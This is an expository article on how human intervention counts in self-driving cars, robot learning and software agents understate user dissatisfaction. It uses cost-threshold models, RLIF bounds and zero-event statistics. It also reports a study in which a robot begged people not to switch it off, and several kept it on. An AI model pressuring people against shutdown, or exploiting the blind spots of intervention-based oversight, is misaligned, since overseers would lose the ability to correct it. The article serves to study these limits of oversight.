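# Intervention cost thresholds and the preference information that intervention counts discard

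## What intervention counts record and what they are used to show

Many automated systems are supervised by a person who can take control, such as a driver in a car that controls its own speed, an engineer watching a robot arm, or a programmer watching a software agent edit code. The system can log each time the person steps in, and the total over a period of use is an intervention count. Engineers use these counts to measure how much human labor a system still needs. They also use them to judge how closely the system's behavior matches what its user wants, assuming that a person who disliked the behavior would have stepped in. How well a low or zero count supports that second use depends on what people tolerate before they step in.

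### The commuter's car

The *overseer* is the person who watches a system act and can take over, stop or correct it. Doing any of these while the system is working is an *intervention*. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) gave Porsche employees a car that controlled its own speed for a week of commuting in southwestern Germany. The car chose its speed from map data, a camera and radar. The driver steered, and could press either pedal or change the set speed at any time. The 17 drivers whose data the researchers kept made 165 drives of about 26 km each. They intervened about 20 times per drive and dictated their reasons into a phone. Most often, the car was working as intended but the driver wanted something else, such as a higher speed through a curve.

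Suppose a commuter in such a car would take a curve at 80 km/h, but the car slows to 70. Her *loss* is how much worse the car's behavior is for her than the behavior she would have chosen, measured by what she would pay to have the curve her way, say 40 cents. Her *intervention cost* is the combined burden of noticing the problem, moving her foot, accepting a small jolt and perhaps switching the system back on afterwards. Her *threshold* is the loss above which she intervenes. If it is $1, she lets the car take the curve at 70, but she brakes if the car closes on a truck in a way she would pay $5 to avoid.

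Her *tolerated range* is all behavior with a loss below $1, from ideal to barely bearable. Within that range, she would still rather take the curve at 78 than at 70, and at 70 than at 60, and some of these differences matter more to her than others. A preference that includes how much better one behavior is than another is a *graded preference*. Very little of this information is left in the count. A perfect curve and a curve with a 40-cent loss both add no entry, while a $5 scare and a $50 scare each add one. Schwager and colleagues mention the same condition in passing when they write that drivers may intervene "if the differences are strong enough".

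### One record, several rates

Counts from records of different lengths are hard to compare, so people divide each count by the amount of use and call the result an *intervention rate*. They measure use in different ways. Suppose the commuter makes ten trips a week, each covering 25 km in 30 minutes. In the first week she touches the controls on only two trips. On one she taps the gas pedal five times, for six seconds each time. On the other she brakes once, which switches the system off, and drives by hand for 17.5 minutes before turning it back on. In the second week she taps the gas pedal twice on each of six trips, for five seconds each time.

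| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 6 | 12 |
| Interventions per 100 km | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Trips with at least one intervention | 20% | 60% |
| Share of time under human control | 6% | 0.3% |

The car did worse in the second week on the first three measures but far better on the fourth. Much of this is due to the design of the pedals. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Porsche system resumes control when the driver releases the gas pedal, but pressing the brake switches the function off until the driver reactivates it. The time under human control therefore depends partly on this design.

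Researchers use rates of all these kinds. The Porsche commuting study reports interventions per drive. Work on robot learning often uses the share of time steps under human control, where a time step is one of the short, equal intervals at which a system picks an action. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, define their "overall intervention rate" as human-controlled steps divided by all steps. In their driving simulator, which runs at ten steps per second, one person controlled 2,900 of 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.29. The "human intervention rate" in *UniIntervene++* (2026), a study of robot arms, also counts human-controlled steps. For software agents, the unit may be a conversation turn or a whole session, as in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

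Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) trained robots on eight manipulation tasks, most of them household chores, over four rounds of human correction and took several measures from the same logs. Takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4%, the share of video frames under human control by 69.5%, and the time under human control per attempt by 72.0%. These figures still depend on the researchers' decision to leave out takeovers shorter than 15 frames.

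Studies also differ in what they count as an intervention. Schwager and colleagues (2026) include changes to the set speed. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, record an event when the assistance switches from engaged to disengaged. Raising the set speed by 5 km/h would therefore count as an intervention in the first study but not in the second.

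Drivers also often switch the system off without objecting to what the car did. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept 6,206 for their analysis of driver behavior. They removed the rest, more than three fifths, because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, or because the road context was unclear. The 2026 Porsche study similarly distinguishes *mandatory* interventions, which the system's design requires, from *voluntary* ones, which the driver makes although the system could have continued. A count that mixes the two overstates how often drivers disliked what the car did.

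### How a system learns from takeovers

Most of the research on intervention rates comes from work on training, and it uses three terms that recur throughout the subject. A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation: for this curve, at this speed, brake this hard. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step. An *action value*, written Q, is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given situation. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, has the standard formula:

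Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + V(s′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onward under the policy, and E is the average over possible next situations. If the rewards are the commuter's own, in dollars, and the rest of the drive is worth $3.00 to her with the curve taken at 80 and $2.60 with it taken at 70, the loss is the difference between the two action values, 40 cents.

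The simplest way to train a driving policy from a person is behavioral cloning, in which the policy learns to copy recordings of the person driving. The policy's small errors lead it into situations that are not in the recordings, where it makes larger errors. In an older remedy, DAgger, the policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches. The expert has to do this without being fully in control of the car, which people do badly.

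*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human expert decide who drives (HG stands for "human-gated"). The expert watches the policy drive and takes over when the car leaves what the expert considers safe, which the paper calls the "permitted set". The expert then brings the car back and returns control. The system records the expert's actions only during these takeovers, adds them to the training data, trains a new policy and repeats the cycle.

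Kelly and colleagues tried this on a two-lane road scattered with stationary cars. They began with 10,000 recorded actions and added 2,000 in each of the next four rounds. The fifth and last round yielded fewer because by then the policy was avoiding unsafe situations without help. They already treated a falling number of interventions as a sign of a better policy.

HG-DAgger is still in use. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents it as an example of human-gated takeover, and Ai and colleagues found that four rounds of it gave the highest final success rate of the four training methods they compared on two simulated tasks. HG-DAgger takes no training data from the periods between takeovers, but later methods do, so they have to make an assumption about what it means when a person doesn't intervene.

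### Why researchers treat the rate as a measure of alignment

The intervention rate is easy to justify as a measure of labor. If a person has to take the controls half as often, that part of the work has halved, though Ai and colleagues note that their figures leave out the effort operators spent supervising between takeovers. Using the rate to measure *alignment*, the fit between a system's behavior and what a person wants, requires a further inference.

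Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *MEREQ* why they use human interventions to evaluate a policy. Their method, MEReQ, starts from a policy that already works and adjusts it to the preferences of the person supervising it. They model those preferences as an internal reward function, which scores situations and actions and exists only in the person's head. If that function were known, they could compute the best policy for it and measure how far the trained policy falls short. Nobody has this function for a real person, so they judge a policy by the share of time steps in an episode during which the human intervenes.

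The algorithm uses the same share to determine when to stop training. In each round, a person supervises the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm divides the number of steps under human control by the total. If the result is below a set level, training stops. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the interventions to revise its estimate of how the person's reward differs from the one behind the original policy, updates the policy and starts another round.

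In the trials with human overseers the level was 0.05, so with 1,000 steps per round, training would stop once the person controlled fewer than 50 of them. One trial used a car in simulated highway traffic, which the person had instructions to keep in the rightmost lane if possible. In the other, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle, and the person was to intervene when it did not aim for the bottom of the bottle. Applied to the commuter, the rule would pass her second week, with its twelve interventions, and fail her first, with six. (Chen and colleagues also ran tests with artificial experts whose rewards they knew, where they could check the fit directly.)

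The rate is also easy to collect, because drivers produce it as they supervise the car and don't have to fill in a form. Some evidence suggests that it tracks how satisfied drivers are. All 17 commuters in the first Porsche study agreed that fewer necessary interventions would make them more satisfied, and the more often drivers corrected the car in situations it could handle, the less satisfied they were. In the later study, 43 people drove a simulator in which the car adjusted its speed profile to their earlier interventions. They intervened less often and were more satisfied than with the standard version.

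These results support the claim that fewer interventions tend to go with more satisfaction, but they don't show how satisfied a person is at any particular count. A developer who stops training when a person intervenes 5% of the time also needs to know how satisfied that person was during the other 95%, when they did nothing.

### Two readings of silence

Two commuters ride in the same car around the same curve. The first does not care whether the car takes it at 70 or 80. The second loses 90 cents every time but intervenes only when the loss reaches $1. Neither touches a pedal, so their logs are identical, even though the first is satisfied and the second finds the loss too small to be worth correcting.

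In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) build a training method on the first reading. They assume that the expert considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, and leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, even if the expert would have acted differently. The algorithm scores actions by cost, so lower is better, and requires the score to be at or below a fixed bound during undisturbed driving and above it shortly before a takeover.

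They justify this by saying that many tasks allow several acceptable solutions and that the user "doesn't really care to distinguish" between them. That must be true for some tasks. Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the early part of each stretch without intervention as satisfactory and have the algorithm learn from it as if the expert had been in control.

Both readings appear in *MILE* (2025). Korkmaz and Bıyık write that when a person chooses not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough". But their model of the decision includes a constant, c, for the effort of intervening. When c is high, the person intervenes only if their own action would be much better than the one they expect from the robot. In their simulations, they adjusted c to keep the intervention ratio below 30%. Raising c lowers this ratio even if the robot's policy stays the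 same. "Good enough" can therefore mean that the person is satisfied with the robot's action or only that changing it isn't worth the effort.

At the end of the week, Schwager and colleagues asked the Porsche commuters whether they had been satisfied with the car outside the situations in which they had intervened. Thirteen of the 17 agreed, three were neutral and one disagreed. The group was small and the question coarse, but at least one driver had been dissatisfied with the car without intervening.

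The instructions operators receive can also change what it means when they don't intervene. In one part of their study, Ai and colleagues compared three operators, whom they told to intervene when failure seemed likely. An operator following that instruction would have no reason to step in if a robot hung up a mug slowly and clumsily but looked sure to succeed.

Either reading must also account for timing. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot for about 200,000 steps. They compared the value of the robot's chosen action with that of the best available action, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over at that moment. People took over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. A person's threshold may therefore apply more to a run of behavior than to any single action, and a few seconds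 without intervention may only mean that the person is waiting to see whether the robot recovers.

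## When it is worth a person's while to step in

The simplest way to write down an overseer's decision is as a comparison of two amounts. She steps in when

loss that stepping in would prevent > intervention cost

With an intervention cost of $1, the commuter puts up with the 40-cent curve and brakes for the $5 scare. The left side counts only the loss she can still prevent. If the car brakes so sharply that her coffee spills, the jolt may cost her $3, but it is over before she can move her foot, so she doesn't step in and the log stays empty. Her threshold therefore equals her intervention cost only when stepping in is certain to prevent the whole loss.

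People seem to weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested an exit, sometimes the wrong one, and each participant could accept it or make the effort to check it. Accepting a wrong exit is much like failing to intervene.

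The researchers varied both the effort of checking the AI's answers and the reward for getting a maze right. When they made the AI's errors easier to spot, people accepted fewer of them. In the most obvious version, where the suggested path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, the 15 participants accepted none. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong answers. To measure the value of saving effort, the researchers offered more or less money for an easier version of the task until participants were about equally willing to do either. Participants valued an explanation drawn on the maze at just under 2 cents more per maze than one written as a list of turns. However, they knew what each correct answer would earn them, while the commuter isn't told that a slow curve costs her 40 cents.

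### Deciding before the outcome is known

The commuter often has to decide before she knows what the car will do. Suppose the car is approaching a truck and may brake late, and a late, hard stop would cost her $5. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that, her expected loss is 50 cents and she doesn't brake. If she thinks the chance is 30%, her expected loss is $1.50 and she brakes. Two drivers with the same preferences and the same intervention cost will therefore intervene a different number of times if one of them trusts the car more. And if the true chance is 30%, the car would have stopped comfortably in seven out of ten cases where she brakes.

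*When To Seek Help* (2024) describes an experiment in which a robot collects objects from grocery shelves. Before each attempt, a supervisor can either rely on the robot or interrupt and collect the object by remote control. The researchers tell the supervisor to maximize a score that rewards collected objects and penalizes human effort. They label every interruption as a bad experience with the robot, reasoning that the person must have expected it to fail. But after an interruption the robot never makes the attempt, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

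Stepping in can also fail. Let p be the probability that the system will cause a loss L if the overseer leaves it alone, q the probability that stepping in would prevent that loss, and k the intervention cost. The rule becomes

p × q × L > k

which puts the threshold at k/(pq). With a cost of $1, an even chance that the car will misbehave and a 60% chance that she can prevent it, the commuter steps in only for losses above $3.33. She pays the $1 every time and gets something for it in 30% of cases. (Any new harm from a botched intervention belongs in k, which includes risk.)

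Failed corrections are common, at least for single actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared what people did when they took over the simulated robot with what the robot would have done at that moment. The person's action had the higher value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A person can make several poor moves and still rescue the task, so q for a whole takeover may be higher. In cars, the danger is that the driver reacts but doesn't do enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an earlier study in which some drivers braked and then could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Overseers decide whether to step in using their own estimate of q, which may be far too high or too low.

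She can also wait. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports the reasons people gave for stepping in while supervising an exploring robot. One experienced operator let the robot explore by itself for a while, then took over because its route was inefficient. A novice stepped in after seeing "continued difficulty".

Waiting before stepping in can make sense. Suppose the car hangs back for no good reason, which costs the commuter 10 cents every ten seconds, and she will have to step in eventually if it doesn't speed up. Waiting ten more seconds costs her 10 cents and may save her the $1, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance that the car speeds up in that time is above 10%. Her estimate of that chance will usually fall as she waits. This would explain why the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study took over only after the robot had stalled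 for a while.

### What goes into the cost

The intervention cost has several parts, and nobody has measured all of them together. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) list those a household robot would need to know about: the physical effort of an action, how much the person likes or dislikes doing it, the overhead of dealing with the robot, and the disturbance when the robot gets in the way. They describe these as personal, dependent on context and hard to quantify. The cost can even be negative if the person likes doing the action. For example, a commuter who enjoys driving may take over from a car that is driving correctly.

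**Effort.** Much of the effort of stepping in to steer a car comes from the design of its controls. For *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars that can keep themselves in a lane. In the Ford and Nissan systems, lane-keeping stays on when the driver steers within the lane. In the Tesla and General Motors systems of the time, it switched off. The owners watched videos of such a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Compared with the other owners, those whose systems stay on were 26% more likely to say they would steer to one side when the pickup was hugging the lane line, and 29% more likely when it had been weaving. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the survey, Mueller suggests that drivers may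 hold back because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

Pressing the brake shuts off all four systems until the driver turns them back on, as it does in the Porsche. In every owner group, fewer people said they would brake and stay behind the weaving pickup with the system on (6% to 13%) than said they would stay behind it when driving unaided (11% to 19%). This is consistent with drivers avoiding the brake because they would have to turn the system back on, though some may have trusted the system to get them past the pickup.

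The survey is limited as evidence about effort because it recorded what people said they would do, and because Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in other ways. Most owners in all four groups also believed that their system stayed on while they steered. If the trouble of reactivating it made some of them reluctant, it must have worked mostly through habit, and Mueller and colleagues describe the influence as largely implicit.

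Stepping in takes more time and effort when the overseer has to leave another task to do it. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* summarizes many earlier experiments, which found that people often forget to return to an interrupted task, and that when they do return they usually take longer and make more errors. The delay can be small. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people needed an extra 485 to 639 milliseconds to resume, depending on when the interruption came. Returning is harder when the task has kept moving. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people tracking target dots on a screen identified an average of 2.53 of them after a 30-second interruption, when guessing would have given 2.08. The commuter has to watch the road anyway, so she has little trouble of this kind. A programmer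 who breaks off her own work to stop a software agent probably has more.

**Delay and risk.** Taking over can make the driving worse for a while, even when nothing is urgent. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), 29 people overtook slow cars in a simulator. They did all the driving on one drive, while on another the car drove itself until they had to take control back to overtake. When they had to take over, they signaled about a second later and swerved more sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration about a fifth higher. The swerving became milder with practice, but their speed remained less steady through all twelve overtakings. The paper also cites an earlier finding that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after a takeover, which is longer than the maneuver lasted.

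On a third drive, the car overtook by itself when the driver moved the indicator lever. Its path differed from the one people steered themselves, but 60% preferred this version, while 37% preferred the one in which they had to take over. Madigan and colleagues conclude that drivers would rather not have to intervene. If so, most of these people accepted driving unlike their own to avoid taking over.

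**Social awkwardness.** *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, spent ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. A loudspeaker announcement then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot said it was scared and begged not to be switched off. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. People who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they had felt sorry for it and six said they had not wanted to act against its will.

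Leaving this robot on did no harm, so the experiment shows that switching it off is socially uncomfortable, but not how much loss people would accept to avoid that discomfort. Someone who leaves a harmless robot on may still stop one that is about to break a window.

### The decision as a probability

People don't apply a cutoff exactly. They misjudge situations, and they act differently on different days. Korkmaz and Bıyık allow for this in MILE by making the decision a matter of probability. In situation s, a person who would take action a if they took over does so with probability

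Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

Q(s, a) is the value of the person's own action. The second term is the average value of the actions a′ that the person thinks the robot may take. The person has to rely on this expectation, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call a mental model of the robot, because the robot doesn't announce its move before acting. The difference between the two terms is the loss the person expects to prevent, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. So c is the expected loss at which the person is equally likely to step in or not.

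The full model also allows for imperfect overseers. Each possible action has a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so the person usually picks a good action and occasionally a poor one. The overall chance of an intervention is the average of the formula over these actions, weighted by their probabilities. Oddly, a person in the model who is about to make a poor move knows how poor it is when deciding whether to take over. This was apparently not true of the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, whose corrections were often worse than the robot's own moves.

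Korkmaz and Bıyık explain the terms with the example of a robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably step in. If the jar is plastic, they expect the same collision but it matters less, so they are less likely to step in. If they believe the robot will stop in time, they leave it alone in either case, even if they are wrong. The table shows what the formula gives if the expected loss is 3 for the glass jar and 1 for the plastic one (both numbers are invented).

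| Effort c | Chance of stepping in, glass jar | Chance of stepping in, plastic jar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.1% |

As c rises, interventions to save the plastic jar disappear from the record first. At c = 3, the person still saves the glass jar half the time but almost never saves the plastic one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık chose c separately for each task rather than measuring it: 3 for a simulated moon landing, 60 for opening a drawer, 75 for inserting a peg, 150 for pressing a button, and 70 for a real robot arm that fitted a block through a hole. The values that the formula compares differ in scale from task to task, so a c twice as large does not mean that stepping in took twice the effort. For the same reason, the researchers also adjusted the standard deviation of the normal distribution, which sets how gradually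 the probability rises. Measured in standard deviations, c is 0.75 for the button, 0.43 for the peg and 3 for the moon landing. With the real arm's settings, a person would take over at about 24% of time steps even if they expected the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

They tested the model's predictions on ten people who supervised the real arm and took over about 30% to 40% of the time. The model was better at predicting when these people would intervene than either a neural network trained on their earlier interventions or a rule that always predicts no intervention. That supports the general form of the model, which they also use to train the robot's policy. But they did not vary how hard it was to step in, so they did not test whether behavior changes as c implies. They also acknowledge that the model looks only at the current situation, which leaves out waiting, and that it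 assumes people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

### Why small faults go uncorrected

Much of the cost of stepping in is the same whether the correction is large or small. The commuter goes to about as much trouble for an extra 2 km/h as for an extra 20. Economists call this a fixed cost and have studied its effects since the early 1950s, first in inventory management. Caplin and Leahy's *Economic Theory and the World of Practice* traces the standard model to a 1951 article by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak.

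Imagine a bakery that pays $50 for each delivery of flour, however many sacks arrive. If it replaced every sack as soon as it was empty, it would spend a fortune on deliveries. It does better to let the stock run down to some level s and then order enough to bring it back up to a higher level S. Hall and Rust, who prove that a rule of this kind is optimal for a commodity trader, write it like this, with q now standing for the current stock:

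order S − q if q < s, and otherwise order nothing

Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that such a rule is optimal over a limited number of periods when each order carries a fixed cost. Iglehart extended the result to an unlimited horizon in *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*. Roys (2007) proved the same for firms that pay a fixed cost whenever they invest.

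An overseer with a fixed intervention cost similarly lets the system drift away from what she wants before stepping in. She then corrects it fully, because a full correction takes no more effort than a partial one. Her log therefore contains no small corrections.

The tolerated range can be wide even when stepping in costs little. Suppose the commuter would like to cruise at 120 km/h on the motorway, and being x km/h off costs her x² cents over the drive. Losses often grow like this because small departures from the best setting make hardly any difference. If intervening costs $1, she tolerates anything from 110 to 130 km/h. If a better control cuts that cost to 25 cents, the range shrinks to 115 to 125. At 1 cent, she still tolerates errors of up to 1 km/h, so cutting the cost to a hundredth of the original only reduces the margin to a tenth.

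In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) studied decisions that are costly to reverse and whose consequences remain uncertain, such as a firm's decision to change its prices. He found a range in which doing nothing is the best choice, and showed why this range matters even when reversing the decision costs little. One result is hysteresis, in which a temporary change in conditions has a permanent effect. Suppose the car is doing 127 km/h when heavy rain starts and the commuter would now prefer 115, so she resets it. When the rain stops, she would like 120 again, but being 5 km/h off costs her only 25 cents, so she leaves the car at 115 for the rest of the drive.

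The economist Andrew Caplin, who worked on these models with John Leahy, considers the loss of information the models' most important feature. In *Aggregation, State Dependence, and Dynamics* he writes that inertia "can hide important information from view", and that nobody has yet built a data set rich enough to apply their theory.

### Corrections that last

So far each correction has helped on only one trip. Suppose the car has a flaw that costs the commuter 20 cents on every trip, such as braking too early for the same roundabout, and that stepping in costs her $1. If a correction lasts for one trip, she would pay $1 to save 20 cents, so she never steps in, however long she drives the car. If the correction lasts for ten trips, the same $1 saves her $2, so she steps in.

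A correction that lasts for n trips is worth making when the loss per trip is above k/n, where k is the effort of making it, measured in dollars. For the commuter, k is $1, so her threshold is $1 per trip if a correction lasts one trip and 10 cents per trip if it lasts ten, though her preferences and the effort of pressing the pedal are the same in both cases. For the 20-cent flaw, she breaks even if the correction lasts five trips.

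Her decision depends on whether she believes the correction will last. If she isn't sure that the car learns at all, she has to consider that a correction saves $2 if it does and only 20 cents if it doesn't, so stepping in pays only if she thinks the chance of learning is above about 44%. If the car needs three corrections before it changes, she must spend $3 to save about $2, so she is again better off leaving the flaw alone.

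A car that learns from its driver, like the later Porsche system, can therefore get more interventions at first than an equally flawed car that doesn't learn. The same may be true of people who know they are training a robot. The ten people who supervised Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot arm saw and rated the retrained policy afterwards, so they had a reason to correct faults they might have ignored in a robot that would never improve.

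## How much dissatisfaction a zero count can hide

Suppose the commuter, with her threshold of $1, tries two cars for 1,000 trips each. Car A has a flaw that costs her 90 cents on every trip, such as hanging back too far on the motorway. She never steps in, so the car's intervention count is zero, but her losses add up to $900. Car B drives exactly as she would on 999 trips, and on the remaining trip she steps in because it makes a mistake that would cost her $5. She loses at most $5 with car B, and less if she catches the mistake in time, yet ranking the cars by intervention count would put car A first.

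The ranking can be wrong even when the counts are far apart. If each mistake costs her the full $5 plus $1 for stepping in, she would be better off with car B even if it made that mistake on 149 trips. An engineer would then see interventions on 15% of car B's trips and none on those of the other car, which is worse for her.

The count can rank two cars correctly. If every loss in one car were half the corresponding loss in the other, the better car could never have more interventions. The count is most likely to mislead when a design change replaces a few large losses with many small ones. A car that brakes earlier and leaves longer gaps will probably scare its driver less often, but it may annoy her a little on every trip.

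### What more trips can establish

Ten trips without an intervention prove little, and 10,000 seem to prove a great deal. What they prove mostly concerns large losses.

Let p now be the probability that the commuter steps in on any one trip. If the trips are independent, the chance of no interventions in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, she would get through 100 trips without stepping in 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out 1%. The usual way to find the highest plausible p is to set this chance to 5% and solve:

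(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If p were above this limit, a count of zero would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call it an upper limit with 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect doctors fear. The approximation is good above about 30 trips. For ten trips it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

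Surgeons have used the same rule to check claims about their own work. During the boom in keyhole surgery, some reported series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a series of n such operations is compatible with a risk as high as 3/n.

For the commuter, 1,000 trips without an intervention put p below about 0.3%. To turn that into a limit on her average loss, divide the trips into two groups. On trips where she has no reason to step in, she loses at most $1. On the others she may lose more, so the calculation needs a cap on how bad a trip can be. If no trip can cost her more than $100, her mean loss per trip is at most

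$1 × (1 − p) + $100 × p = $1 + $99 × p

The table gives this limit for records of different lengths, at ten trips a week.

| Trips without an intervention | Time needed | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on mean loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 weeks | 3% | $3.97 |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 0.3% | $1.30 |
| 10,000 | 19 years | 0.03% | $1.03 |
| 100,000 | 190 years | 0.003% | $1.003 |

The upper limit approaches $1 but never falls below it, because a car that cost her 99 cents on every trip would produce the same clean record. The lower limit stays at zero, since a perfect car would produce that record too. After 19 years without an intervention, her mean loss could be anywhere from zero to $1.03 a trip, or up to about $535 a year. More trips reduce only the part of the upper limit that comes from rare, severe failures.

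Even that part depends heavily on the cap. If a trip could cost her $10,000, the limit after 1,000 trips would be about $31 instead of $1.30. Without a cap there is no limit. Suppose a car has a 1 in 2,000 chance per trip of a crash that costs $1 million. Its mean loss is $500 per trip, yet three in five such cars would complete 1,000 trips without giving the driver a reason to step in.

The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent, but a commuter's trips are not, because she drives the same roads, often in the same weather and past the same roadworks. If all ten trips in a week always had the same outcome, 1,000 trips would contain only 100 independent tests, and the limit on her mean loss would go back up to $3.97. A thousand trips in dry weather also provide little evidence about how the car drives on ice, and trips made before a software update may provide little evidence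 about how it drives afterward.

The other assumption is that she always steps in when the loss exceeds $1. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who collect evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The 3/n rule deals only with the second question. If the commuter is distracted and steps in on only half the trips where the loss exceeds $1, the 0.3% limit on interventions becomes a 0.6% limit on such trips, and the limit on her mean loss rises to $1.59.

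The $1 floor also applies only to losses she can still prevent. If the car spilled her coffee on every trip with a $3 jolt she couldn't prevent, her count would be zero and her mean loss would be $3. If stepping in may fail, her threshold rises and the floor rises with it, to $1.67 per trip when stepping in works 60% of the time. A developer has to know her threshold to work out the floor.

### Losses that add up over many actions

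So far each trip has had a single loss, but a driver may judge each maneuver separately. If the car takes 20 curves on the way to work, and the way it takes each one costs the commuter 90 cents, she never intervenes if she compares each loss with her $1 threshold, yet the trip costs her $18. A system that picks an action ten times a second has far more chances to cause losses too small to prompt an intervention.

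In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) calculated how large the total can become. Their method trains a policy to avoid interventions, and they wanted to know how bad a policy could be if it avoided them as well as possible.

The overseer in their model has two policies in mind. The expert policy is what she would do at the controls herself. The reference policy is the standard by which she judges the system, and it may be the better of the two, since a person can often see that a robot is inserting a peg badly without being able to do it well. She is likely to step in when

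Q_ref(s, her own action) > Q_ref(s, the system's action) + δ

Q_ref is the action value when the reference policy makes every later choice, and δ is her threshold, in the same units as the rewards. When the loss exceeds δ, she steps in with probability β, for example 95%. When it doesn't, she still steps in by mistake 5% of the time. So even the best policy has some interventions, and the theorem is about a policy that has as few as possible.

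Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its size. The maximum total value, for a policy that earns 1 at every step, is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

**From one action to the total.** The link between the two is the performance difference lemma, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits to Sham Kakade and John Langford and proves step by step. Imagine that the trained policy controls the car for one step and then hands over to the reference policy. The total value differs from that of the reference policy only by the loss from the first action. Now let the trained policy act for two steps before handing over. This adds the loss from the second action, multiplied by γ. A third step adds another loss, multiplied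 by γ², and so on. In the end the trained policy is in control throughout, and its whole shortfall is the sum of the losses from its single actions:

V_ref − V_trained = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

V is the total value of each policy, and each ℓ is the loss at one step, measured with Q_ref. The sum is over situations that the trained policy reaches, so the formula includes the effects of the policy's earlier errors.

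The rest of the derivation uses the threshold. In the proof, the overseer compares the system's action with the reference policy's choice as well as with her own. A policy that has as few interventions as possible never loses more than δ at any step, because it could reduce its interventions by choosing a better action there. At steps where it chooses the same action as the reference policy, it loses nothing. Let ε be the share of steps at which the two policies choose differently, with earlier steps weighted more heavily, as in the sum. The average loss per step is then at most δ × ε, and the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

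V_ref − V_trained ≤ δε/(1 − γ)

The same argument works with the expert policy as the standard. (Luo and colleagues take ε as the larger of the two shares of disagreement, so that one formula covers both.)

**The theorem's other term.** The reference policy may itself fall short of the best possible policy, so the full bound is

V_best − V_trained ≤ min(V_best − V_ref, V_best − V_expert) + δε/(1 − γ)

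Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the commuter's standard is worth 90, and her own driving is worth 70. The first term is then 10, the smaller of the gaps between the best policy and the other two. It would be 30 if she could judge the system only by her own driving. This term doesn't measure dissatisfaction, because she doesn't miss a better way of driving that she has never thought of. Only the second term depends on her tolerance for small losses.

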